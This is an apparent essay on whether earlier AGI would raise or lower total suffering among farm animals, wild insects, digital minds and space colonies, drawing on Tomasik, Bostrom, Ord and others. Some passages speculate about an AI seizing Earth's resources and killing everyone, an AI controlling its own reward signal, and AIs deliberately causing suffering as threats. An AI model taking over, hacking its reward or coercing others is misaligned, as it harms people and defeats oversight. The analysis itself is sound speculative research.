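*Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* lists seven conditions for cultivated meat to succeed. Someone has to direct AGI at it, solve the remaining science, build factories that can make it cheaply, get it past regulators, overturn the bans (seven US states have them) and persuade people to eat it. The seventh condition is that all of this happens together and soon enough to matter. If each condition had an independent 90% chance, all seven would hold only 48% of the time. One reader called this the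 wrong approach, because the conditions may be correlated and countries can pass and repeal bans for decades before things settle. Another objected that superintelligence would probably follow soon after AGI, and that it makes no sense to expect regulators and farm lobbies to carry on as usual once machines do nearly all the work. The author accepted that most of the conclusions fail in that case, but thought laws and tastes might still change slowly.

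If animal farming survives, AI could make it worse. Disease and the cost of labour limit how tightly farmers can pack animals together. Antibiotics loosened the first limit in the twentieth century by keeping animals alive in conditions that would once have killed them, and automatic monitoring could loosen both. The pessimists in *What could AI mean for animals?* expect AI to remove "the last few constraints on how badly we can treat farm animals". *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* argues that AGI would speed this up, because systems that optimise farms for efficiency alone could spread across millions of them, raising both production and suffering before advocates had time to respond.

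AI could also make farming kinder by making society richer. Animals on factory farms live badly mainly because treating them well costs money, and *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* suggests that a very rich society might hardly notice the expense. However, the same post notes that farmers already forgo many improvements that would cost very little.

Using the 32% estimate in the k × (A − B) formula, ten years' acceleration prevents 3.2 years' worth of present farm suffering if farming that survives AGI causes as much suffering each year as it does now. If surviving farming becomes twice as bad, through larger numbers or worse conditions, acceleration adds 3.6 years' worth. Acceleration has no net effect on farm suffering if surviving farms cause about 47% more suffering than today's. With the blogger's 56%, they would have to cause well over twice as much as today's. Neither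 estimate rests on much data, and both assume that people much like us will still exist and need food.

### Wild animals

Tomasik estimates very roughly that there are 500 billion wild mammals and birds and 10¹⁸ insects, or more than 100 million insects per person. Writers have long disagreed about whether wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness. Pessimists point out that a female cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of her offspring survive to breed. If the others can feel anything before they starve or are eaten, most lives in the species are short and end badly. Optimists can answer that most of the young die before they can feel anything, and that the survivors may spend most of their time feeding and resting in reasonable comfort.

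Wild Animal Initiative, which promotes research on wild animal welfare, thinks nobody knows. For the great majority of species, scientists cannot say how sentient the animals are, or how to measure their welfare if they are sentient. Stress measurements don't settle the question, because stress can rise with pleasure as well as displeasure.

The dispute matters less if we count only suffering, because having fewer wild animals reduces the total, however happy they were, provided the remaining ones don't suffer more as a result. But calculating the total still requires a figure for how much an average animal suffers, which nobody has.

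After AGI, people or machines could leave ecosystems alone, improve them, replace them with industry or destroy them. In the table below, wild-animal suffering before AGI is set at 100 units a year, and the other figures are invented.

| What happens to ecosystems | Suffering per year after AGI | Change if AGI comes ten years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 100 | 0 |
| Deliberately improved | 80 | −200 |
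| Half displaced by industry | 50 | −500 |
| Destroyed | 0 | −1,000 |

Leaving nature alone has the most support. Wild Animal Initiative observes that conservationists and animal rights advocates generally oppose intervening for the animals' sake. A richer society might even give land back to nature, in which case the first row would rise above 100 and acceleration would add suffering.

Deliberate improvement could mean contraception for species that breed far beyond their food supply, or genetic changes that spread through a population. Wild Animal Initiative had expected the research to take 50 to 100 years, but thinks AI might do it in a few. Modelling and monitoring would speed up first, while experiments that involve handling live animals would not speed up until robots were much better. The group's strategy director guesses the field needs about twenty years to mature enough for decision-makers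 to take its advice seriously. If AGI arrives well before that, people could have the power to redesign ecosystems but little idea which changes would help.

Destruction is the simplest case. An AI that took over Earth's resources and had no use for biological life would end animal suffering for as long as it stayed in control, but it would also kill everyone. Displacement is less drastic and has a long history, so there is some evidence about it.

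#### What people have already done to wild animals

To estimate how far humanity has reduced the number of insects, Tomasik started from a 2014 review by Dirzo and colleagues, in which an index of invertebrate populations fell by 45% in forty years. Tomasik suspected that this overstated the decline and assumed 10% instead. With 10¹⁸ insects, a 10% decline means 10¹⁷ fewer alive at any time. Dividing by 7 billion people gives about 14 million insect-years prevented per person per year.

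Most of the criticism of this figure also comes from Tomasik. An index that averages the declines of different species can fall much faster than the total number of animals. If elephants decline by 80% and mice, which are a thousand times as numerous, do not decline, the average decline is 40% but the total hardly changes. In a well-known German study, the mass of insects caught in traps fell by 78% in 24 years, but the traps were in one nature reserve and caught mainly flying insects. Mites and springtails in the soil may have held steady or increased. Plant growth, which feeds nearly all of these animals, seems to have fallen by only about 5% worldwide. As a check, Tomasik assumed that forest holds one and a half times as many insects per hectare as other land. On that assumption, the shrinking of forests from about 46% of the world's land to 31% would have cut insect numbers by about 6%.

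*Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* complains that discussions of the subject keep returning to this one cautious estimate, while animal advocates often assert that wild animals would multiply enormously without people. Fishing may have increased the number of fish. For the smallest animals, the author knows of no good evidence that numbers have risen or fallen. If those animals count, even the direction of humanity's effect is therefore uncertain.

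Tomasik also compared the wild animals that people prevent with the animals they farm, and the result depends on how much each animal counts:

- **Mammals and birds only.** If people have reduced wild numbers by 10%, they prevent about 50 billion animals. If a farmed animal suffers twice as much as a wild one, the 24 billion on farms count as 48 billion, and the two roughly cancel.
- **All animals, by number of neurons.** Even if farm life is five times as bad as wild life, farmed birds and mammals count for about 3 × 10¹⁵ insects. The prevented insects number 10¹⁷, about thirty times as many.
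- **All animals, by body mass.** Cattle alone count for 7 × 10¹⁶ insects, so farming probably causes at least as much suffering as people prevent in the wild.

Tomasik thinks insects deserve more weight than their body mass would give them, and leans tentatively towards the view that humanity has so far reduced animal suffering.

#### If people die out

Acceleration may also change the chance that humanity dies out while other animals survive. According to *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals*, farming would then stop, and most domestic animals would be killed by predators or, like dogs and horses, come to resemble their wild ancestors. Wild animals would move into the fields and cities. If people have reduced wild animal numbers by 10%, a full recovery would increase them by about 11%. But numbers might not rise, because there would plausibly be many more large animals, which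 need a lot of food.

Earth could stay habitable for animals for hundreds of millions of years, so a change of 11% matters less than whether anyone would ever have helped them. Human extinction would remove that possibility, at least until another species developed technology, and that species might start farming too. But if humans survive, they might never help wild animals, or might try to preserve as much wilderness as they can. These considerations left the author less sure than before whether human extinction would be better or worse for animals. The author also notes that other writers have given reasons not to raise the risk of extinction, even for people who think extinction would reduce suffering.

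### How much the date can change

Because suffering cannot fall below zero, AGI arriving ten years sooner could prevent at most ten years of suffering at present levels, even if it ended all illness, animal farming and painful deaths in the wild on its first day. That is a huge amount by ordinary standards, equal to the suffering in about 80 billion years of human life, 240 billion years of farmed animals' lives and 10¹⁹ years of insect life. From the date when AGI would otherwise have arrived, the world would be equally free of suffering either way.

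Suffering has more room to increase. Farms could multiply, and civilisation could also run digital minds. Tomasik expects artificial minds eventually to account for most of the suffering on Earth. Plants typically store about 1% or less of the sunlight that reaches them, while solar panels turn around a fifth of it into electricity, so computers could run on far more energy than animals get from plants today. If digital minds can suffer and people treat them carelessly, a year after AGI could contain many times more suffering than a year before it. Earth's limited land and sunlight would still cap the total.

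These limits apply to the timing effect, but the probability effect grows with the length of the future. Suppose AGI either ends some kind of suffering for good or lets it continue for another thousand years. If acceleration lowers the chance of ending it by one percentage point, it adds ten years of that suffering in expectation, which is the most that AGI arriving ten years earlier could prevent. Wild animals may have 500 million years ahead of them, so for their suffering a drop in that chance of one in 50 million would cancel the same gain.

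Acceleration reduces suffering on Earth if AGI relieves illness and poverty among people without greatly increasing the population, if it replaces animal farming or makes it much kinder, and if few digital minds suffer. AGI's early arrival must also not make these outcomes less likely. Acceleration increases suffering if AGI makes animal farming cheap but leaves it cruel, if people run many suffering digital minds, or if haste makes either outcome more likely to last.

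If insect suffering counts, the effect on wild land may outweigh all of this. Weighted by neuron count, the birds and mammals on the world's farms suffer about a third of one per cent as much as wild insects do. Grazing takes up roughly a quarter of the world's ice-free land. If AGI replaced all farming of birds and mammals with cultivated meat, and a tenth of the grazing land grew back into forest, Tomasik's assumption about insects in forests implies that wild insect numbers would rise by about 1%. This would add about three times as much suffering as ending the farming prevented. If insects feel nothing, replacing the farming would be one of the largest reductions in suffering that earlier AGI could bring.

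## Suffering if civilisation expands beyond Earth

The amount of suffering possible on Earth is limited by the planet's land and sunlight, but a civilisation that expanded into space would not have those limits. Gottlieb thinks it reasonable to assume that futures with space colonies hold the vast majority of expected future value or disvalue, because most of the beings who might ever exist would live in them. Whether expansion also accounts for most expected suffering depends on how likely it is and on what would live in space.

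### Whether AI would expand

Tomasik thinks that, except in a few unusual cases, a sufficiently advanced AI would expand into space, if only to build supercomputers and learn more. He argues that this holds for almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better with more computing power, and nearly all the matter and energy for computers lies beyond Earth.

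An AI with limited aims might stay on Earth. Its designers could, for example, ask for any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, rather than the best possible plan. Bostrom doubted that this would keep an AI on Earth, because the first plan it found might be very complicated and use cosmic resources, and the AI would have no reason to look for a simpler one. Tomasik replies that designers could make the AI consider simple plans first, or penalise plans that operate on a cosmic scale. Such an AI might even kill everyone and still not expand into space.

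An AI that controls its own reward signal might also stay on Earth, since it can already reward itself there. Tomasik expects this only of simple AIs. A more intelligent one might expand into space to protect its source of reward from aliens, or to find out whether physics allows it more reward before the stars burn out. An absolute ban on colonising space could also keep an AI on Earth, provided the ban survived every time the AI rewrote its own code.

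The points above apply to an AI that makes its own plans. An AI that does only what people ask will go to space only if somebody asks it to, but a single group with enough energy could be enough. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how quickly a civilisation could spread between galaxies, lists some candidates: space enthusiasts, certain religious groups, utilitarians who want to fill the universe with value, and dissidents trying to get away. A government with no interest in expanding might still send out probes to stop others from doing so. Competition also encourages expansion. *On Eating the Sun* argues that whoever has more machines has an advantage over rivals, and predicts that machines will have consumed most of the sun within 10,000 years, which it considers a conservative estimate. The post allows that this pressure could ease if one side won or the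 strongest rivals began to coordinate.

These arguments may overstate the chance of expansion. If advanced intelligences were common and nearly all of them expanded, some should be here by now. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago, but nobody has seen any. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, in which case we can't infer from the absence of visitors whether our own civilisation will expand. Or civilisations may die early, or meet some limit on automation or on how long machines can work in space, and then ours may stop there too. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that such limits exist, because the same obstacle would have to stop every species without exception. Still, the absence of visitors is a reason to put the probability of interstellar expansion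 somewhat lower than Tomasik's argument alone would suggest. It is weaker evidence about expansion within the solar system, since we would probably not notice a civilisation that had filled the space around one distant star.

### The solar system as a middle case

A civilisation could grow enormously without visiting another star. Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the sun's light. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a way to collect the rest with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors that orbit the sun and focus its light on generators.

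The metal would come from Mercury, where machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels. A tenth of the power would launch material off the planet, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram, and the rest would be used for processing or lost. Half of the material would become mirrors. Each batch of mirrors would take five years to make and put in place, and would then send a third of the energy it catches back to Mercury to speed up the mining.

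Those figures imply rapid exponential growth. In five years, one square kilometre of collectors can power the launch of enough metal for more than 600 others. Six rounds at that rate would cover a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit, an area of about 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own model, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years. The exact inputs matter little so long as each collector can power the launch of enough metal for many more.

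The design depends on robots that can mine, refine and build on that scale without people. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines will eventually be able to do any task that people can. They also mention engineering problems, such as how to cool Mercury's core while digging it up. Their design is good evidence that physics permits a swarm within decades of the first digging, but it doesn't show when the digging would start.

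The finished swarm would deliver about seven trillion times the power humanity uses today, more than anyone could use on Earth. Dawn Drescher calculates in *Welfare biology and AI* that waste heat equal to just 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C. Anyone who wants vastly more computing therefore has to put it in space, where there is room to radiate the heat away.

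The table below gives a rough sense of scale. It is based on a common estimate of 300 million habitable planets in the Milky Way, the assumption that the galaxy is as bright as 20 billion suns, and Armstrong and Sandberg's count of 116 million galaxies that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach.

| Where the light falls | Amount of light (Earth = 1) |
|---|---|
| Earth | 1 |
| All habitable planets in the Milky Way | 3 × 10⁸ |
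| A swarm around the sun | about 2 × 10⁹ |
| Swarms around every star in the Milky Way | about 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Swarms around every star in the reachable galaxies | about 5 × 10²⁷ |

These numbers measure the energy available for running minds, not how many minds there would be or how many of them would suffer.

#### What a swarm would do to Earth

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block Earth's sunlight. Drescher calculates that on the 31-year schedule, sunlight on Earth would hardly change for 27 years, drop by a few per cent in the 28th, and mostly vanish in the last two or three. Plants would stop growing and nearly all animals would die. Drescher expects the surface to freeze within months and the oceans over centuries.

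A swarm may warm Earth rather than cool it, because most of the energy it collects ends up as heat, and some of that heat would reach Earth as infrared radiation, which plants can't use. A swarm made of solar panels would also have to stay cool to work well, as Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* explains. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that such a structure could stay cool enough and leave Earth habitable only if it extended beyond Earth's orbit, and that it would warm Earth even then. A partial version, about twice as far from the sun as Earth is, would turn 4% of the sun's power into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 °C.

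Drescher argues that a swarm's owners could spare Earth by leaving a narrow band empty, so that no mirror ever came between Earth and the sun, and that this would give up only about 0.004% of the collecting area. That estimate treats the sun as a point. The real sun is over a hundred times as wide as Earth, and an empty band that let light from its full width reach Earth would take up about 0.7% of the sphere. Any mirror that circles the sun freely also has to cross the plane of Earth's orbit twice on each lap, so the mirrors would need engines, or crossings timed for when Earth was elsewhere. Someone would also have to replace broken mirrors for as long as the swarm lasted, and steer the waste heat away from Earth.

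Sparing Earth would therefore take more resources than Drescher supposes, though probably only a small share of what a civilisation using a whole star would have. Whoever ran the swarm would do it if they cared enough. A swarm that blocked the sun's light from Earth would end nearly all animal life there, along with the animals' suffering. But those animals live on one two-billionth of the sun's light, so even a very low rate of suffering in whatever the swarm powered with the rest could outweigh theirs.

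### Where suffering in space could come from

#### Wildlife on other planets

People might carry wildlife to other worlds by terraforming, or remaking a planet so that life from Earth can live there. They might also send capsules of microbes to distant planets to start evolution afresh, or contaminate a planet by accident. Drescher notes that bacterial spores and tardigrades (microscopic animals) can survive decades of radiation and vacuum.

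Tomasik thinks the capsules are probably the bigger problem in the long run. Terraforming would take at least thousands of years, and by then digital minds, which don't need breathable air, would probably have got there first. Capsules are small and easy to send, and some people consider it a moral duty to spread life. However, animals took more than three billion years to appear on Earth. Microbes on a new planet might never evolve into animals, and if civilisation expanded in the meantime, somebody would probably want to use the planet for something else.

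Wild animals on other planets would also be a relatively small source of suffering. If all 300 million habitable planets in the galaxy had as many animals as Earth, those animals would live on less than a seventh of the light that a swarm of solar collectors around the sun alone could capture. In Tomasik's invented figures for a future under human control, wild animals account for 0.2 units of suffering, compared with 60 for experiments and other scientific work.

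#### Simulated ecosystems and minds

Much of that scientific work would consist of simulations. Tomasik imagines scientists replaying evolution to predict what aliens are like, and exploring minds that evolution never produced. Other people might want simulated pets or simulated nature to look at.

How much suffering these simulations could contain depends partly on their level of detail. Tomasik points out that reproducing a planet exactly would probably take a computer at least as big as the planet, so a superintelligence with a billion planets to build from could study about a billion at most. To study more, it would have to simplify, perhaps by modelling the cells of living things and representing the rest in less detail. It might also run physical experiments in laboratories that copied the air and temperature of other worlds. Ecologists already get useful results from very coarse models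 of ecosystems, which presumably contain nothing that could feel pain.

Drescher's estimate for replaying the last 500 million years of animal evolution uses an intermediate level of detail, the single neuron:

1. The animals alive at any moment have about 10²⁵ neurons between them. Over 500 million years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that makes roughly 10⁴¹ neuron-seconds.
2. A detailed model of one neuron needs about 10⁷ operations for each simulated second, so the whole history needs about 10⁴⁸.
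3. A swarm that used all the sun's light could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
4. Dividing 10⁴⁸ by 10⁴² gives 10⁶ seconds.

A million seconds is about 12 days, but Drescher writes three weeks. Most of the gap comes from rounding, since keeping the 1.6 from the first step gives about 18 days.

The computing speed is a larger source of error. Drescher assumes machines that use a million times the Landauer limit, the least energy with which physics allows a computer to erase one bit. At room temperature that limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the sun's entire output would power about 10⁴¹ operations a second rather than 10⁴², and one run would take between four and five months. Colder computers would be faster. A tenfold error hardly matters to a civilisation with billions of years of sunlight ahead, but a change in the level of detail could. Drescher estimates that one run would take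 about 30 million years if the AI had to model molecules as well as neurons, in which case a million runs would take far longer than the sun will last.

The estimate also relies on assumptions about what the simulated animals feel. Most of them are nematodes and arthropods, some with only about 300 neurons, and Drescher counts every second of each life as potential experience. The simulations would involve suffering only if real worms and mites can suffer and a program that copies their neurons can too. Someone who gave the first claim a 10% chance, and the second a 10% chance if the first is true, would count only 1% of the total. For a million runs, that 1% would still equal about five trillion years of animal life on Earth. The number of runs is at least as doubtful. An AI might learn enough from one run, or learn what it wanted about aliens without any.

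#### Workers and their parts

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, becoming less likely to repeat actions that score badly. Tomasik worries that a large AI might contain huge numbers of programs that learn this way, some of them similar enough to the pain circuits in our brains to suffer. Tomasik calls these suffering subroutines and thinks any kind of advanced AI might use them, whoever built it.

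Drescher tentatively compares today's reinforcement learners to nematodes, because they learn from bad outcomes but generally have no model of themselves. The worst off might be an agent stuck on an impossible task, with no way to improve its score, or one whose training punishes it both for helping and for refusing. The analogy is loose, because a negative score is a number that changes a program, and Drescher leaves open whether the program feels anything when it receives one.

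Robots that build factories on unfamiliar planets would have to avoid danger and notice when things were going wrong. Tomasik finds it plausible that they would feel something like stress or fear if they used algorithms like those of animals to do this. Their makers might let them switch off pain when they had to sacrifice themselves for the project, much as social insects die for their colony. Even then, a robot might be distressed at failing in its task.

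Once the factories were running, though, they might need few minds. Fixed machinery could make most products without facing hunger, predators or many accidents, and a few intelligent supervisors could handle any problems. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who adds that people need consciousness mainly for new tasks that demand attention. A superintelligence that had mastered everything might do without it, as an experienced driver does on a familiar road. Tomasik is sympathetic to the general idea but sees an exception where the product is itself complicated. For example, a civilisation that valued novelty and rich experience would keep a great many minds running for their own sake.

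The amount of suffering from this source is very hard to estimate, even roughly, because nobody knows which features of a program, if any, would make it feel pain, or whether efficient designs would have those features.

#### Cruelty and carelessness

Some people enjoy causing pain, and cheap computing would let them create simulated victims. Tomasik also worries about people who mean no harm, such as players who kill conscious monsters in a video game, or guests at a simulated party who never notice a spider eating an insect on the ceiling. In Tomasik's made-up figures, simulations run for their own sake cause 100 units of suffering and sadists cause 15. That ranking seems sensible, since indifference is far more common than sadism. However, a sadist would choose the worst suffering, so anyone who gives special weight to extreme suffering might reverse the ranking. AI systems in conflict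 might also cause suffering deliberately, as a threat or in war.

Tomasik suspects that something unexpected could matter more than any of these. If physicists discovered a vast new source of computing power, for example, he expects most people would want to use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

### Reasons to expect less suffering

A common fear is that competition will favour civilisations that care only about expanding as fast as possible. Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, has argued that caring about welfare need not be a disadvantage. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. One wants only to spread, while the other wants to fill star systems with people leading happy lives but postpones this and spreads as fast as it can until no new galaxies are within reach.

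The second civilisation's probes carry only their instructions for what to do afterwards as extra data. Every probe already needs an enormous amount of data for navigation and manufacturing, so the instructions might add a billionth to the data and slow the probe by a trillionth. After ten billion light years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which matters less than chance differences in the distances between stars. In an endless universe, even this small lag would eventually let the faster side claim almost everything, but cosmic expansion keeps moving distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends long before then.

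Armstrong and Sandberg's figures support the assumption about data. They estimate that one gram of diamond could in principle store all the data that existed in the world when they wrote, plus a record of the brain connections of everyone in Britain. They also expect probes to fly straight to distant galaxies rather than hop from star to star, so only two or three generations of probes would separate the furthest colony from home. This leaves little opportunity for goals to drift.

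Shulman's argument shows that an expanding civilisation would have the resources to be kind, but people would still have to choose kindness. Instructions to cover planets with wildlife would weigh just as little. Shulman was asking how much of the universe would go to worthwhile lives, and ranking civilisations by the amount of suffering could give a different order. A civilisation that created trillions of happy people might also, through accident or neglect, create far more suffering than one that only wanted to spread, which might leave behind star systems with hardly any minds in them.

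Limited resources could keep wildlife out of space. People value nature, but they also want food, homes and entertainment, and on Earth they have usually put those first. Farming now takes up nearly half of the habitable land. In space, a forest would compete with every other use of the same energy, and a civilisation that was good at getting what it wanted would probably give forests only a small share.

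The argument seems right that wildlife would get only a small share of a star's energy, but a small share is still a lot of energy. A millionth of the sun's output equals the sunlight that falls on about 2,000 Earths. The uses that crowd out wildlife would also include a lot of computing, so expansion may only replace suffering animals with digital minds, about which we know much less. The argument works better for someone who thinks happiness can make up for suffering, because they would consider a future with a few forests and an immense number of happy people very good, even though the animals in those forests would suffer just as much.

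Expansion could also directly relieve any suffering that already exists beyond Earth. The philosopher David Pearce called such projects "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik likes the idea but doubts it would achieve much. Any life out there may be mostly bacteria and plants. Environmentalists would want to leave it alone, and other people might not want to spend the energy.

Tomasik's more fundamental objection is that living things on planets use very little of their stars' light. Suppose that all 300 million habitable planets in the galaxy contained as much suffering as Earth, and that rescuers ended all of it. If they also built swarms around every star to power computers, those swarms would collect about 150 billion times as much light as the planets had received. Total suffering would then fall only if the computers caused less than a 150-billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as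 the wild animals had, as would be the case if the computers felt nothing. It would also fall if the rescuers ended the animals' suffering without building the swarms.

Drescher sees hope in the possibility that superintelligences in distant parts of the universe might cooperate without ever making contact. If they reason alike, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose, and so act on a compromise they would all accept. Drescher suggests that a simple rule against creating new suffering could be part of it. Agents that learn by reinforcement avoid bad states in themselves, and animals that help raise one another's young tend to be more empathetic. Minds descended from such animals, or trained on their writings, might therefore care about others. AIs that followed the rule would avoid running the evolution simulations. They might still take over other stars,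 partly to prevent new suffering from evolving there.

Drescher calls this rule only a plausible candidate, and the bargaining theory it requires is undeveloped. The rule's first premise supports it weakly, because an AI can avoid bad states of its own while being indifferent to anyone else's. The stronger support comes from empathy, which an AI might not inherit. If AIs did cooperate in this way, expansion could be one of the better outcomes, even by the standards of people whose priority is preventing suffering.

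### Why expansion can dominate the sum

Existing suffering, on Earth or on any other planets that have it, cannot fall below zero. Finite energy also limits new suffering, but swarms of solar collectors around stars throughout the reachable galaxies would receive over 10²⁷ times as much light as Earth does, and stars will keep forming for trillions of years. A civilisation with those collectors could keep adding minds that might suffer long after it had relieved all the suffering that existed before.

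Because of this asymmetry, expansion can increase expected suffering even if it is very likely to go well. Suppose expansion has a 99.9% chance of ending all suffering. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, civilisation builds a single swarm around the sun, and its computers cause a hundredth as much suffering per unit of energy as life on Earth now causes per unit of sunlight. Each year, the bad cases would then contain about 20 million times Earth's present suffering. Weighted by their probability, they add about 20,000 times Earth's present suffering to the expected total, while the good cases can remove at most what Earth has now. Expansion would reduce expected suffering only if the chance of the bad outcome were below about one in 20 million.

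Someone can therefore believe that expansion would very probably reduce suffering and still expect it to increase the total.

The conclusion depends on digital minds being able to suffer. If they can't, the suffering in space comes only from living people and animals, and civilisation would have to take very large numbers of them to other worlds before expansion mattered much more than what happens on Earth. But ignoring expansion would require near-certainty that digital minds can't suffer. In the example, a 1% chance that they can would still leave about 200 times as much expected suffering as there is on Earth today.

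## When expansion begins, and whether it begins at all

Bringing AGI forward could make expansion begin sooner, and could also change the chance that anything from Earth expands at all. Most people who have studied these effects want civilisation to spread, so they count starting earlier and surviving long enough to expand as gains. Much of their arithmetic still works if we measure suffering instead of value, but several of the effects change sign.

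### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost because starlight goes unused while expansion is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. Each century of delay therefore loses around 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. If minds need bodies and each star can support only 10 billion people, the loss is still more than 10 trillion lives a second.

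Despite what looks like an overwhelming case for haste, Bostrom concluded that even a slight change in the chance that expansion ever happens matters more than its date. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could delay expansion by years or decades at most. By his reckoning, a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

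Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for a timing effect, the loss from starting expansion late. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the phrase, writers now often use it for a probability effect, the loss if expansion never starts, for instance because an asteroid kills everyone.

Bostrom's exchange rate implies that a year's delay loses less than one part in a billion of what civilisation could use. A common estimate today is about one part in 10 billion, and two rough calculations come close to it. First, a star like the sun shines for about 10 billion years, so each year of waiting wastes a ten-billionth of its light. Second, because space is expanding, light that leaves Earth today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 billion light years away. Light that leaves next year will fall about one light year short of that limit, which shrinks the reachable volume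 by three parts in 16 billion, or about two in 10 billion. At one part in 10 billion, 100 million years of delay is as bad as an extra percentage point of risk.

Bostrom assumed that the lost lives would have been worth living, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide tolerable conditions. The same calculation applies to lives that are not worth living. If one simulated life in a billion were miserable, starting expansion a second earlier would add 10²⁰ miserable lives, about a billion times the number of people who have ever lived. Delaying expansion would then prevent suffering, and making it more likely would add suffering. Probability and timing would still trade off at the same rate, so making expansion one percentage point likelier would add as much suffering as starting it 100 million years sooner.

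Bostrom made an exception for utilitarians who care mainly about people who already exist. They have to value speed as well as safety, because nobody alive today will benefit from space colonies unless medicine advances quickly. He returned to this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. How large civilization eventually grows hardly matters to someone who counts only the suffering of people alive now.

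### Whether the end moves too

Bostrom's calculation assumes that the stars burn out on schedule, however early anyone reaches them. Ord gives formulas that show how much depends on this. Written for suffering, with s₀ for the amount per year now and s₁ for the amount per year at the end, moving all of history forward by k years changes the total by

k × (s₁ − s₀) if the end has a fixed date

−k × s₀ if the end moves forward by k years as well

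Neither formula includes the length of the future. A civilisation that lasts a billion years gains no more from a ten-year head start than one that lasts a million, provided they finish at the same level. The estimate of one part in 10 billion follows from the first formula if civilisation spends nearly all of 10 billion years at full size, because one extra year then adds a ten-billionth of the total. Ord also considers a civilisation that spreads in every direction and grows with the cube of time. If it kept growing until the end, its last year would contain four times as much as an average one, and a year's head start would add four parts in 10 billion.

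In the essay for Forethought, Ord considers the case where speeding up progress also brings the end forward. He compares it to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. If the songs instead stand for years of suffering, skipping one is an improvement.

An expanding civilisation's end date is probably closer to fixed. No decision made on Earth changes how fast distant galaxies recede, and few disasters could destroy colonies around many stars at once. Ord describes a similar case, in which progress brings growth forward but doesn't change when the long decline happens, because that depends on the stars. The gain then depends on the level reached at the peak, and Ord notes that Bostrom had this kind of head start in mind. A civilisation confined to Earth could more easily bring about its own end, so its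 end date is more likely to shift with progress.

These formulas describe progress of every kind moving forward together. Earlier AGI would bring expansion forward by the same number of years only if the lack of AGI were what was delaying it. If expansion were held up by the lack of a treaty on who may dismantle Mercury, getting AGI ten years earlier might bring expansion forward by two years or not at all. AGI would probably make later progress faster too, but someone who builds it early isn't responsible for all that extra speed if others would have built it anyway. Ord reasons in the same way about farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers brought forward a faster era that would have come anyway.

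Ord mentions one complication that could matter more than all of this. Skipping a year may also mean skipping that year's risk of catastrophe.

### Getting through the dangerous years

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the danger from superintelligence with the dangers it might remove. It uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as nuclear war, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, and step risks, such as switching on the first superintelligence, which come all at once with a particular event. Delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make that step safer, but it also leaves people exposed to the other risks for longer.

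McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that safety research would reduce this by about one percentage point a year. For the other dangers, McAleese used estimates from *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk in which Ord puts all natural risks combined at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. The state risks add up to roughly 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the yearly reduction from safety research. McAleese concludes that if those were the only other dangers, people could wait a thousand years to build superintelligence without much added risk.

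The main reason to hurry is the risk from other new technologies. Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 from other risks that people create. Together these come to about 8%, nearly as much as Ord's 10% for AI. If superintelligence arrived before these dangers and stayed under control, it could help people avoid them, and AI would be the only great danger they had to face.

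Spread evenly over a century, the 8% risk from new technologies is about 0.08 percentage points a year, a twelfth of the yearly gain that McAleese expects from safety research. On these figures, delay is safer until a year of research lowers the risk from AI by less than 0.08 points. That could happen sooner than it seems, since McAleese expects research to slow once the easier problems are solved. The yearly gain would still exceed the yearly state risk even if McAleese's one-point guess were a hundred times too high. But it might fall below the risk from new technologies if the guess were only ten times too high and the 8% somewhat too low. Faster AI might also change when those technologies become dangerous, for example by helping people engineer a pandemic before it helps them stop one.

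Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely. In the simplest version, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. The cumulative risk X is the sum of that risk over all future time, and the chance of surviving for good is e⁻ˣ. Faster progress means spending less time at each level of technology, so X falls.

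Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, after which it is safe. The chance of survival is 61% if the stage lasts 100 years and 78% if it lasts 50. If progress stopped for good halfway through, catastrophe would eventually become almost certain, because the yearly risk would never go away. A burst of progress can make the next few years more dangerous and still improve the overall chance of survival, because the safe period arrives sooner.

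Several conditions have to hold:

- **The danger must eventually fade.** If the risk never falls far enough for X to be finite, catastrophe is certain sooner or later and a temporary acceleration makes no difference.
- **Progress must not slow down later to make up for the burst.** If it does, the world spends less time at some levels of technology and more at others, and the effect could go either way.
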